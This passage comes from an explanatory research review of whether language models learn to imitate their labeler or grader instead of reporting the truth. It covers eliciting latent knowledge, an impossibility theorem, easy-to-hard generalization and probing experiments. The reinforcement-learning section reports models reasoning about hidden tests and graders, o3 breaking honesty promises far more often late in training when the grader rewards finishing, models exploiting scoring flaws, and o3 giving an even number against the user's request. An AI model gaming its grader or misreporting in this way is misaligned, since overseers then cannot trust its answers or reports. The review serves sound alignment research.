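Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that if training favored honest answers when the data were perfect, it would still do so with few enough errors. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, they think the training could clearly tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, or less than one expected error. This limit is much stricter than the 151 errors above because they don't assume a known lead. They discuss wrong labels only in an appendix, since they see several promising ways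 to deal with them and consider the inductive bias a more fundamental obstacle. They note that some other researchers regard the errors as the main difficulty.

Harris and colleagues make a related conjecture about language models. A pretrained model may not learn scattered mistakes in the feedback, because the intended behavior is a simpler explanation of the feedback as a whole. It is more likely to learn a systematic error if a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, greatly reduces the loss.

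### The impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument with *causal influence diagrams*. In these diagrams, arrows connect three kinds of variables: facts about the world, an agent's decisions and the utility that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides.

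One of their examples is a model that judges whether computer code is correct. Y is whether the code is actually correct, E is the verdict of the evaluator, a human engineer, and D is the model's answer. The utility U is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. If the engineer can see whether the code is correct, there is an arrow from Y to E. For code with subtle flaws, that arrow is missing, and the engineer has to guess from other evidence.

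A change in circumstances, such as a switch from ordinary to deliberately misleading code, counts as a new *distribution*. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if it gets the highest possible expected utility on each one. It is *honest* if it always gives the answer it considers most probable. An honest agent can be mistaken, but Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true.

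According to their first theorem about the evaluator, if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes in labeling, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and answers as the evaluator would. Mistakes are learnable if, for some question in training, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth, given everything the agent can see. On such a question, the agent gets more utility from giving the evaluator's likely verdict than from giving the answer it believes, and a robustly capable agent always chooses the higher utility. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the distribution and the agent's answer affects only its own utility.

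On a yes/no question whose answer the agent knows, a mistake is learnable only if the labeler is more likely to be wrong than right. A labeler that is wrong on an unpredictable 10% of questions makes no learnable mistakes, but one that is wrong 60% of the time on a recognizable type of question does. In the bit calculation, a labeler-predicting model can gain from any error rate, even one below 50%, that it predicts better than its rival does. However, a few errors may not outweigh a preference for honest answers in that calculation. The theorem doesn't allow for such a preference, because an agent that gives up any utility is no longer robustly capable.

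The second theorem is about perfect labels. It has four conditions:

1. Training rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes on some other distribution.
4. The training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, meaning that it might produce any of them.

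Under these conditions, training may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator instead of an honest one.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. Exactly the same policies are best for both goals on the training distributions. Friedl and colleagues then consider an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere. This agent is robustly capable in training, so an indifferent strategy might produce it. On the distribution where the evaluator is wrong, the agent gives the evaluator's answer even though it has the information to give a more accurate one.

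### What the theorem leaves open

The second theorem depends mostly on its fourth condition, that the strategy might produce any agent that does well in training. If a bad agent does well in training, the strategy might therefore produce it. Friedl and colleagues contribute a precise definition of the agents and a proof that such a bad agent exists.

The paper's abstract says that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior can be certain to produce an honest agent, but the proof doesn't cover every such strategy. Even with feedback only on answers, gradient descent could be more likely to produce one of two equally good models, as the simplicity argument supposes. Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so if the developers knew that gradient descent reliably produced the truth-reporting model, the strategy wouldn't be indifferent and the theorem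 wouldn't apply. Nobody has yet established which model gradient descent is more likely to produce.

The theorem also doesn't give the probability that training will produce a model that predicts the labeler. For almost any training set, there is a network that fits it perfectly and fails on everything else, yet trained networks often generalize well. A model that predicts the labeler may be much more natural to learn than such a network, but showing this requires a separate argument.

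The theorem also doesn't rule out the penalties in the 2021 report, which are meant to make training prefer one model over another. At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. The worst case is harder than the theorem's setting in one respect. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, while Christiano and colleagues worry most about an AI system whose concepts don't match ours.

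Developers could also examine the model's internal activations. Harris and colleagues cite studies that used activations to predict whether a statement is true, in one case without any labels. This may reveal knowledge that doesn't show up in the model's answers. But if developers choose the predictor by how well it fits the same easy questions, they still can't tell whether it tracks the truth or what people believe.

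A method can also be useful without certainty. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a model with a second, honest persona that developers can activate to have the model report on itself. The persona was 96% accurate at detection on an Anthropic benchmark of hidden, fictional ways to game a reward. An outside observer can't see these tricks, so the paper presents the result as strong evidence that the persona draws on the model's own knowledge, but says the persona probably relies partly on shortcuts.

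In one experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right, and each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility. They then tested the model with a prompt that gave the evaluator a suggestibility of zero, a value it had never seen in training.

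The model wrongly agreed with the user 22% of the time on average, compared with 48% for models that got no description or a randomly chosen one. That average covers nine training runs with very different results. In six, the model learned to respond to the description, but in the other three it kept agreeing with users, as the original model did.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles with labels that described the slant. When they asked for unbiased writing, 65% of its responses were even-handed, compared with 50% without the labels. The original model scored 82%, so the labels undid only part of the harm from the slanted data.

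These results suggest that a model can sometimes extrapolate from flawed evaluators to a better one. The training data contained several evaluators whose flaws differed in a way the model could detect. A set of correct labels from a single labeler lacks this variation. The developers also had to know what the flaws were to describe them, so the method helps less with a blind spot that nobody has noticed.

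## Whether the difficulty mix itself teaches a model about its grader

Harris and colleagues described each evaluator to their models in words. An ordinary training set has no such description, but its difficulty mix partly depends on who labeled it, so a capable model might work out the labeler's limits from the mix alone. For this to make the model's answers wrong, five premises have to hold:

1. The model represents difficulty roughly as it is for the labeler.
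2. It can infer a hidden regularity of a dataset from many separate examples.
3. It can represent a particular labeler, including the labeler's typical errors.
4. Training rewards it for using this knowledge.
5. Its answers to hard questions then differ from the truth.

The first three have some support from experiments on related questions. The fourth is the most doubtful, at least for ordinary supervised training, where a model learns to reproduce given answers to given questions.

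### Do models represent difficulty as people judge it?

Lugoloobi and Russell got their correlation of 0.88 for competition problems with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a model's activations. They fitted each probe on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others, using difficulty scores based on how often human contestants had solved each problem. The correlation was 0.81 for a second set with human scores, programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. This makes it less likely that the lower figure of 0.58, for problems rated by models' results, reflects something odd about one set of competition problems. Models with only half a billion parameters do nearly as well on the math competition problems, reaching 0.82 or more.

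A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Lugoloobi and Russell also shifted a small math model's activations along the probe's direction. Shifting them toward "easy" raised the model's accuracy on another set of competition problems, and shifting them toward "hard" mostly lowered it. Much of the gain came from the model writing code instead of repeating itself until it ran out of space, so this direction may represent more than difficulty.

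Models can be much worse at stating difficulty. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, often rated hard programming problems as easy. When it rated "hard" problems that it had written itself, it labeled nearly all of them medium. This isn't a serious problem for the first premise, which needs only the internal representation.

A bigger limitation is that the labeler may not be a person, and human ratings mainly reflect difficulty for people, as Sun and colleagues point out. If a weaker model supplied the labels, the 0.58 is more relevant. If a program supplied them, the relevant difficulty is whether the program can check the answer, which none of these probes measured.

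### Can models infer a pattern that no single example contains?

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between "City 50337" and various known cities. None of the statements identified City 50337. Afterwards, the model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. They call this *inductive out-of-context reasoning*, because the model combines evidence from many training examples that are not in its prompt.

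Two of their other tasks are more like inferring a difficulty mix. In one, the model saw individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was, which takes an average over more than 100 examples. In another, each output came from one of two functions, and the pair had no name in the data, just as a labeler's habits usually have no name in a training set. The models did better than the baselines on all five tasks, but not reliably. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some functions, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task tested on both models.

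Later work extends this to facts about behavior and sources. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarizes a study in which models trained to choose risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models were trained on examples that agreed with reliable sources and contradicted unreliable ones. The models then absorbed more from the reliable sources, which is close to learning about a labeler.

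In these experiments, however, the evidence was in the content the models learned to produce. Treutlein and colleagues computed the loss only on the answers, and the location of City 50337 determined every answer about it. A difficulty mix instead affects which questions appear, and a model that can infer a city from distances may still learn nothing from a pattern in questions it never has to predict.

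In the Paris experiment, a selection rule accidentally affected what the models learned. To rule out easy solutions, Treutlein and colleagues used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the unknown one. The trained models were then worse at estimating distances to nearby cities, probably because they had trouble giving distances outside the range they had seen. The rule for choosing questions had changed the range of answers, and the loss covers answers. Similarly, a math filter that keeps only integer answers could teach a model to give an integer even when no limit exists, and the model could make this mistake without knowing anything about the labeler.

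### Can models recognize a particular labeler?

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested this with BERT, an early language model, on three datasets for which crowdworkers wrote the questions or sentences. Telling the model who wrote each example raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be due to chance.

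They also trained BERT to identify the five most productive writers in each dataset from the text alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA writers but below 0.5 for the MNLI writers.

A model that does badly on a new writer's questions may have received harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30% of one writer's examples from the test set to the training set. If the questions were just harder, this should have made little difference. On the two question-answering datasets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, so the models had been missing something specific to the writer. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed.

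These crowdworkers wrote the text, so BERT could recognize them by their wording. A radiologist who only picks a label for each scan writes nothing, so the only clues to the radiologist's identity are which scans have labels and which labels are wrong, or just which scans have labels if every label is correct.

A model can also learn patterns that come from the labeling procedure as a whole. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, discusses GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments labeled with the emotions that at least two annotators chose. A model trained on these consensus labels predicted them better than 87% of the annotators did. Kucharski concludes that the model had at best learned the rule for combining judgments, not a general theory of emotion. But a consensus is less noisy than one person's opinion, so a model could predict it better than most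 individuals without representing any of them.

Other researchers model annotators or test-takers on purpose. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) uses representations of individual annotators to improve a model, and *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) applies language models to the curves that relate a person's ability to their chance of answering a question correctly. Representing people's limits directly helps a model with this kind of task, but it may not help a model that only has to answer questions.

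The difficulty mix can show that the labeler avoids hard questions, but not which wrong answers the labeler would give to them. A model needs those answers to predict the labeler, and it would have to get them from elsewhere, for instance from what it has already learned about common misconceptions.

### The loss usually covers answers, not questions

The strongest objection to the argument concerns what training rewards. The log-probability of a labeled example has two parts:

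log P(x, y) = log P(x) + log P(y | x).

The first part is how well the model predicts the question x, and the second is how well it predicts the answer y given x. The selection rule determines which questions appear, so it mostly affects the first part, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains only the second.

The objection is most convincing when every label is correct. The right answer to an easy question is the same whether the labeler skipped 400 harder ones or none, so knowing about the skips can't improve the model's prediction. In Aitchison's theory, filtering out questions this way does affect what a model learns, but only because the likelihood includes the filter. The usual training loss has no such term.

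Some training methods teach a model to predict the questions as well as the answers. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) contrasts supervised fine-tuning with a method that computes the loss on the instruction, question and answer together, as pretraining does with ordinary text. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) argues that training on a set of texts shifts a model's distribution toward that of the texts, leaving their statistical fingerprints in its output. A difficulty mix could be one of these fingerprints.

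The 1,000-question example gives an idea of the size of this reward. Suppose a model starts out expecting all five difficulty levels to be equally common, as they are in the pool. Learning the true mix of the 524 labeled questions would save

Σ q(d) · log₂ [q(d) / p(d)] ≈ 0.48 bits per question,

where q(d) is the share of level d in the training set and p(d) its share in the pool. This comes to about 254 bits in total, more than the 75 bits at stake in the labeler's eleven or so errors. If the loss covers only the answers, the saving is zero.

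But a model gains those 254 bits by predicting that questions will be easy, not by changing any answers. It could do this without connecting the mix to a labeler, since many combinations of pools and labelers produce the same mix.

### Two ways around the objection

A model may have learned a lot about labelers before fine-tuning begins, because pretraining text includes questions with their answers, from school quizzes, forums and exams. Inferring who wrote a text helps a model predict how it continues, so the model may already tend to answer easy questions as the typical author of such questions would. This tendency would only need to survive fine-tuning, and correct labels on easy questions don't train it away.

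*Out-of-Context Abduction* offers some support for this, since it is about models that use facts from earlier training to interpret later examples of behavior. If a model has read that one group of annotators skips proofs, it might recognize that group's work. But this is much easier if something else in the data also points to the group.

The objection is also weaker if the model sees many examples at once, because the earlier questions can then help it predict the next answer. Suppose a dataset combines the work of two labelers with the same competence curve. One skips hard questions, as in the example, and the other answers everything. Each block of text contains questions from only one of them. If the first ten questions are all from levels 1 and 2, the odds in favor of the cautious labeler are

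(0.706 / 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 290 to 1.

If the next question is at level 3, the cautious labeler's submitted answer has a 3% chance of being wrong, and the other labeler's has a 10% chance. The model can predict the answer better if it has inferred which labeler wrote it, so even a loss on answers alone rewards it for using the difficulty mix to identify the labeler.

Identifying the labeler helps only if some of the submitted answers are wrong and the dataset comes from more than one labeler. If one labeler produced the whole dataset, the model can learn that labeler's error rates without using the difficulty mix.

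There is little direct evidence on how well models do this. Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of their training examples in a prompt, without letting it reason in writing, and it essentially failed on three of the five tasks. Fine-tuning worked better on all five. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, though, and even GPT-4 did better in preliminary tests.

### Reinforcement learning with the same grader

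The objection applies least to reinforcement learning, where the labeler, usually called a *grader*, scores the model's own answers. If the same kind of grader scores a model on thousands of tasks and sometimes rewards the wrong thing, the model can get a higher reward by learning the grader's habits. Developers have recently reported models that reason about their graders in this way.

OpenAI describes this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). "Metagaming" means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the model's scenario, such as hidden tests. During one part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in general became more common in tests of both alignment and ability. In at least one test, it rose steadily while the model's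 reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain that rise.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes how the company searched for awareness of graders using a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. Most of the awareness it found didn't appear in the model's text. This awareness was usually just a belief that a grader existed, but sometimes the model seemed to choose actions to satisfy the grader. Both kinds became more common during training, mainly in coding tasks where Anthropic considered a model-based grader easy to exploit.

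Anthropic then weakened the internal representation of being graded, and the model's reward on these tasks fell. This is the most direct evidence that training can reward a model for thinking about its grader. The changes in behavior were mostly in presentation, such as whether the model pointed out minor judgment calls or announced that it had followed instructions. Anthropic ran these analyses on a version of the model that differed from the final one in important ways.

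Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader and measured the effect on behavior. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

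| Version of o3, before safety training | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader's supposed wishes much more closely, even though the leadership always wanted the opposite. A similar test on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, showed the same upward trend on average across 14 sets of tasks. Some evidence beyond o3 comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which compares models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In all but one of the paper's evaluations, the later versions exploited scoring flaws more often on average.

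These results support the fourth premise for reinforcement learning, but none shows that the difficulty mix taught the models about their graders. Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences in the documents. The models in the OpenAI and Anthropic studies received scores on their own answers, which are much more direct evidence about a grader than the choice of tasks. The mix probably contributes little, if anything, to what such a model learns about its grader.

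### What a model would do where the labeler has no answer

Even a model that understands its labeler perfectly might not give wrong answers to hard questions. Suppose it has learned that its labeler never judges questions at level 5. It would reproduce the labeler's errors only if it gave the answer the labeler would guess when forced, which would be right half the time. It could instead decline to answer, as the labeler did, or conclude that nobody will grade the question and answer in some other way, perhaps truthfully.

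Højmark and colleagues make a related point about models that seek a grader's approval. If no grader is present, that approval is undefined, so nothing ties the model's behavior to what the developers want. This is a reason to worry, but it isn't enough to predict any particular wrong answer.

The clearest departures from the intended answer occur when a model expects the grader to reward something else. In one transcript, a user asked o3 for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and o3 gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues selected this example to illustrate the behavior, so it doesn't show how common the behavior is. It also involves a conflict between two instructions rather than a fact that the labeler didn't know.

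Low accuracy on hard questions wouldn't settle the matter either, because a model that reports the truth can also fail for lack of ability or practice. The sign that a model is imitating its labeler is that it makes the same mistakes as the labeler.

### A test on the questions the labeler skipped

The skipped questions may be a good place to look for this sign. After the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center, received 197 proposals in a prize contest for solutions. *ELK prize results* describes one family of proposals that tries to identify a labeler-predicting model by how useful it is for predicting people.

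A model that reports the truth also gives the same answers as people wherever they are right, so the test needs some human behavior that differs from good reporting. The Alignment Research Center suggests using the answers people would give when uncertain, which the training set leaves out, or people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

In the 1,000-question example, the test could work like this:

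1. The developers ask the labeler to answer the 476 skipped questions anyway, and keep these answers out of training.
2. They train a small auxiliary model to predict these answers from the main model's activations.
3. If the auxiliary model learns this unusually easily, the main model probably contains a working model of the labeler.
4. The developers penalize the main model for this and continue training.

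Comparing answers directly shows roughly how much there is to detect. The labeler's answers at level 5 are unpredictable coin flips, which leaves 280 skipped questions at levels 1 to 4. The labeler would get about 201 of them right, so a perfect truth-reporting model would agree with the labeler on 72%. A labeler-predicting model could agree on all of them if the labeler's errors were fully predictable, but would agree on fewer if some were random slips.

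A low score wouldn't rule out a labeler-predicting model, however. Any such model has a more complicated, scrambled version that does the same thing but that an auxiliary model can't easily adapt to any other task. If predicting the labeler is much simpler than reporting the truth, even the scrambled version can be simpler than a truthful model. With the 9,000-bit gap in Christiano's invented figures, scrambling could add 5,000 bits and the result would still be 4,000 bits shorter. A penalty on useful predictions might therefore lead training to the scrambled version. Because of this counterexample, the Alignment Research Center gave the proposal an honorable mention but no prize.

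This is another worst-case argument, and the danger comes mostly from the fourth step. If developers only measure how well the activations predict the labeler, training puts no particular pressure on the model to hide the information. OpenAI similarly warns that training against a model's written reasoning or against probes may just make metagaming harder to detect. In 2026, Anthropic could still find and weaken representations of the grader, so at least some of this information wasn't scrambled.

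### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied only the difficulty mix while holding label accuracy fixed. Geva and colleagues varied the writers, Treutlein and colleagues varied hidden facts that determined the answers, and Højmark and colleagues varied beliefs about the grader.

The labeler should make common human mistakes on hard questions, because a model can't deduce an arbitrary false rule from a difficulty mix. The questions should have at least four options, because when the labeler is wrong on a yes/no question, a model that is also wrong must give the same answer, whether it copied the labeler or made an ordinary mistake. With four options, a model that picks at random among the three wrong ones would match the labeler only a third of the time.

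Every training label has to be correct, and the labeler has to be right on every training question, because a correct label on a question the labeler would get wrong would favor the truth-reporting model. From a large pool of such questions, researchers could draw two training sets of 500. One would have the cautious labeler's mix, with 181, 172, 114, 29 and 4 questions at levels 1 to 5. The other would have 100 at each level.

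This comparison alone isn't enough, because a model trained on more hard questions may also get better at them. The other comparisons in the table therefore keep the questions and labels identical.

| Comparison | What changes | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mix or even mix | Share of hard questions | Whether the mix has any effect |
| Two explanations for the same easy mix | Earlier documents say that the labeler skips what they can't judge, or that a budget cut removed the hard questions | Whether the model draws conclusions about the labeler |
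| Loss on answers or on whole examples | Whether training rewards predicting the questions | The objection about the loss |
| One question at a time or 20 together | How much of the mix is visible at once | The effect of shared context |

The second comparison uses the method of Højmark and colleagues. The documents must describe only why questions are missing. If they also described how a model should answer, the model could simply imitate what it has read.

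The researchers would then test each model on hard questions that the labeler gets wrong in a predictable way, and measure the share of wrong answers that match the labeler's. They would also train a copy of the starting model on correct answers to similar hard questions, to check that it can answer them. Each condition would need many training runs, since results can vary as widely between runs as they did for Harris and colleagues.

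If the easy mix produces more wrong answers than the even mix, but they match the labeler's no more often, the model has probably just had too little practice with hard questions. If matches increase only when the documents attribute the mix to the labeler's limits, the model is using information about the labeler but needs an explanation to connect it to the mix. The model would be learning about its grader from the difficulty mix itself if, without any documents, matches were more common with the easy mix than with the even one, and if documents attributing the mix to a budget cut made them less common again.

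## Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

Researchers have often studied a simpler question than the one in that experiment: how well does a model answer hard questions after training only on easy, correctly labeled ones? This *easy-to-hard generalization* determines how much accuracy a developer loses when the labeler skips the hard questions. Hase and colleagues measure it by the *supervision gap recovered*:

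(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised).

All three terms are scores on the same hard questions. "Easy" is the score after training on easy examples, "Hard" is the score after training on hard ones, and "Unsupervised" is the score with no examples. Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without examples, 57% after training on easy examples and 60% after training on hard ones. Training on easy examples then recovers 7 of the 10 points between the unsupervised and hard scores, or 70% of the gap.

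The ratio does not show the size of the gap. If hard examples raised the score only from 50% to 51%, easy examples that did the same would recover 100% of the gap by adding one point. With a gap this small, mismeasuring the "Easy" score by half a point would also change the ratio by 50 percentage points.

### Early evidence that easy examples are enough

Hase and colleagues mainly tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. They usually put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, and in other runs they trained on 160 examples. The easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The table gives their results for examples in the prompt, with 95% confidence intervals.

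| Questions | Measure of difficulty | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| School science | Grade level | 96% ± 10 |
| School science | Expert rating | 98% ± 36 |
| School science | Thinking skill required | 100% ± 20 |
| Science and math | High school or college | 97% ± 59 |
| Yes/no trivia | Number of facts to combine | 72% ± 93 |
| School word problems | Number of steps | 79% ± 60 |

The evidence is good for school science but weak for the rest. For trivia, the interval runs from −21% to 165%, so training on easy examples could have been useless, or better than training on hard ones.

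Llama 2 also knew much of the material already. On school science questions of all difficulties, ten solved examples raised its accuracy from 86% to 92%. On the word problems, eight examples raised it from 5% to 56%, and eight examples can't have taught the model arithmetic. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples bring out knowledge from pretraining. They doubt that the examples taught only the format of the answers, because accuracy varied with the examples' difficulty even when the format stayed the same.

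The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and even third-grade science examples recovered 57%. Model size made little difference, at least between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

These results partly justify skipping hard questions when labeling. Hase and colleagues also mislabeled some examples on purpose, hard ones at twice the rate of easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, a simple classifier trained on the easy examples did better on college questions than one trained on the hard examples. A labeler who would often get hard questions wrong may do less damage by leaving them out. But the added errors were random, and a labeler's real errors may not be.

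### Where the gains stop

Chess puzzles cover a much wider range of difficulty. The website Lichess rates each puzzle as if it were an opponent, raising the rating when people fail to solve it and lowering it when they succeed. In a 2023 experiment that used only correct labels, researchers fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. They tested the models on puzzles rated above 2000.

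Fine-tuning on easy puzzles improved the models on the test puzzles as a whole, and often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, the models did about as well as before fine-tuning or slightly worse, so the training recovered none of the gap. Pretraining had included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the models were already strong and easy puzzles could add little.

The slight decline has at least two possible explanations. The models may have become used to puzzles with simple solutions, or they may have begun to answer as a weaker player would, which would be close to predicting a limited labeler. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured only accuracy, not whether the models' wrong moves matched those of weaker players.

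Kordi and colleagues tested the whole range of difficulty more systematically. They split each of six datasets into ten equal bins by difficulty, using their ratings from models' results. They fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time, tested them on the other nine, and compared the results with those of the same models before fine-tuning.

Models gained most on difficulty bins close to the one they had trained on. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and at large gaps some models did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, training on the easiest bin helped with neighboring bins, but performance fell quickly from about the middle of the range. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at the easy questions.

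Several differences between the two papers could explain why they disagree:

- **The measure of difficulty.** Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, which have little relation to difficulty for models. Their "hard" questions probably included many that models find easy.
- **The number of groups.** Two or three groups put many questions of similar difficulty on either side of a boundary. Ten bins allow much larger distances.
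- **The starting model.** Llama 2 had no training in following instructions, so a few examples could help it a lot. Kordi and colleagues started from models that already had such training, which may have left less to gain.
- **The score.** Kordi and colleagues report the gain over the original model and not the share of a gap. If easy and hard examples each add one point, the gain is tiny but the gap recovered is 100%.

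On school science, for example, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any difficulty bin. This may not contradict the 96 to 100% in the table, because there may have been hardly any gap left to recover.

Wrong answer keys could also affect scores in the hardest bins, because a question with a wrong key can look hard, as in Humanity's Last Exam. A model trained on easy questions could then lose points in those bins for answering correctly.

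Which paper is more relevant depends on whether people or a weaker model supplied the labels. Either way, training on a single difficulty bin creates a more extreme gap between training and test questions than most real training sets have. In the 1,000-question example, the cautious labeler still answers 120 questions at level 3 and 34 at levels 4 and 5. Kordi and colleagues leave training on such mixtures of difficulty levels to future work.

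### Changing the share of hard examples

Two 2026 papers vary the difficulty of the training examples and reach opposite conclusions about how much it matters.

Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, trained a translation model to follow a glossary. For instance, a Spanish software company might want to keep the English term "pull request", which a translation model would normally translate. Liao and Melero called an example hard if an earlier version of their model, without the glossary, failed to produce a term the glossary required. They then trained the model on mixtures with the same number of examples but different shares of hard ones.

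The model used 78.7% of the required terms when trained without hard examples and 89.9% when trained only on hard ones. Training on a mixture with 25% hard examples gave 71% of this improvement. A random sample of the data came within 1.3 points of the best result because about half of the data was hard. General translation quality was about the same for all the mixtures with hard examples and slightly lower without any.

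These examples were hard only in the sense that the model's usual answer was wrong. A labeler could look up the right term in the glossary, so the result doesn't show that a developer needs labels for questions the labeler can't answer.

It is a small, practical version of the tie between two models. When the glossary term is the one the model would have chosen anyway, "follow the glossary" and "translate as usual" fit the example equally well. Only examples where the two differ reward following the glossary over translating as usual, and a moderate share of them was enough to produce most of the gain. For truthfulness, the corresponding examples would be correct labels on questions the labeler gets wrong, but there is no reference like the glossary to supply those labels.

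Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* that difficulty barely mattered in *on-policy distillation*, where a student model writes its own solution to a problem. Training then makes each word or part of a word in that solution more likely if a teacher model gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher's probability is lower.

In one experiment, the teacher attempted each math problem four times, and students then trained on one of three sets of 25,000 problems: those the teacher always solved, those it never solved, or a random selection. The students reached nearly the same accuracy whichever set they trained on. Even grade-school problems produced over 80% of the usual gain. Mixing difficulties had no clear advantage, although leaving out problems that the student already solved every time added about half a point.

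The method never uses a correct answer, which explains how problems the teacher never solves can still be useful. Li, Kong and colleagues conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning, not the answers to particular problems.

A student can pick up a teacher's weaknesses in the same way, even in a subject missing from the training set. One teacher specialized in math and was worse at science than its student. Training with this teacher eventually lowered the student's science score below its starting point, even when all the training problems were about math. However, this teacher judged every word the student wrote, which provides far more information than a label. The effects also spread to other subjects mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

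### Why better scores don't show truthfulness

All the results so far measure skill, meaning how often a model's answers to hard questions match the answer key. But a model that reports the truth and one that predicts the labeler's answers can match the key equally often.

In the 1,000-question example, the labeler would get 240 of the 400 questions at levels 4 and 5 right, or 60%. A model that predicted the labeler perfectly would also score 60%. If training on easy questions raised a model's score from 52% to 60%, the model might have become better at the subject or better at predicting the labeler. A score of 80% would show that the model wasn't only predicting this labeler, but it might still be predicting someone better informed.

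This alternative is realistic for exam questions, because the people who wrote the third-grade science questions knew much more than third-grade science. A model that had learned to give the answer an exam writer would consider correct could do well on college exams, and would go wrong only where exam writers do. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples may encourage a model to rely on an internal representation of truth. A representation of what exam writers believe would also explain their results.

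To separate the two, researchers need questions on which the labeler is predictably wrong and the truth is known.

### Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer differently depending on the name in the prompt. The training answers were correct when the prompt mentioned Alice and contained systematic errors when it mentioned Bob.

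Each of the 12 datasets had its own rule for Bob's errors. In addition problems, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. In questions about capitals, he thought the largest city in each region was its capital. Eight base models and 12 datasets made 96 of these "quirky" models.

The main experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers ranked each dataset by difficulty, for instance by the size of the smaller number in an addition. They called the first quarter easy and the last quarter hard.
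2. They recorded a quirky model's internal activations while it read Alice's easy questions.
3. They trained a linear probe to predict the correct answers from these activations.
4. They applied the probe, without further training, to the activations for Bob's hard questions.

Alice and the model would both answer Alice's easy questions correctly, so a probe could fit the training data by tracking either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. On Bob's hard questions, these often differ.

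Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Labels used to train the probe | Questions in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's answers | Bob's hard questions | 0.53 |
| Correct answers to Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 0.79 |
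| Correct answers to Alice's questions | Alice's hard questions | 0.87 |

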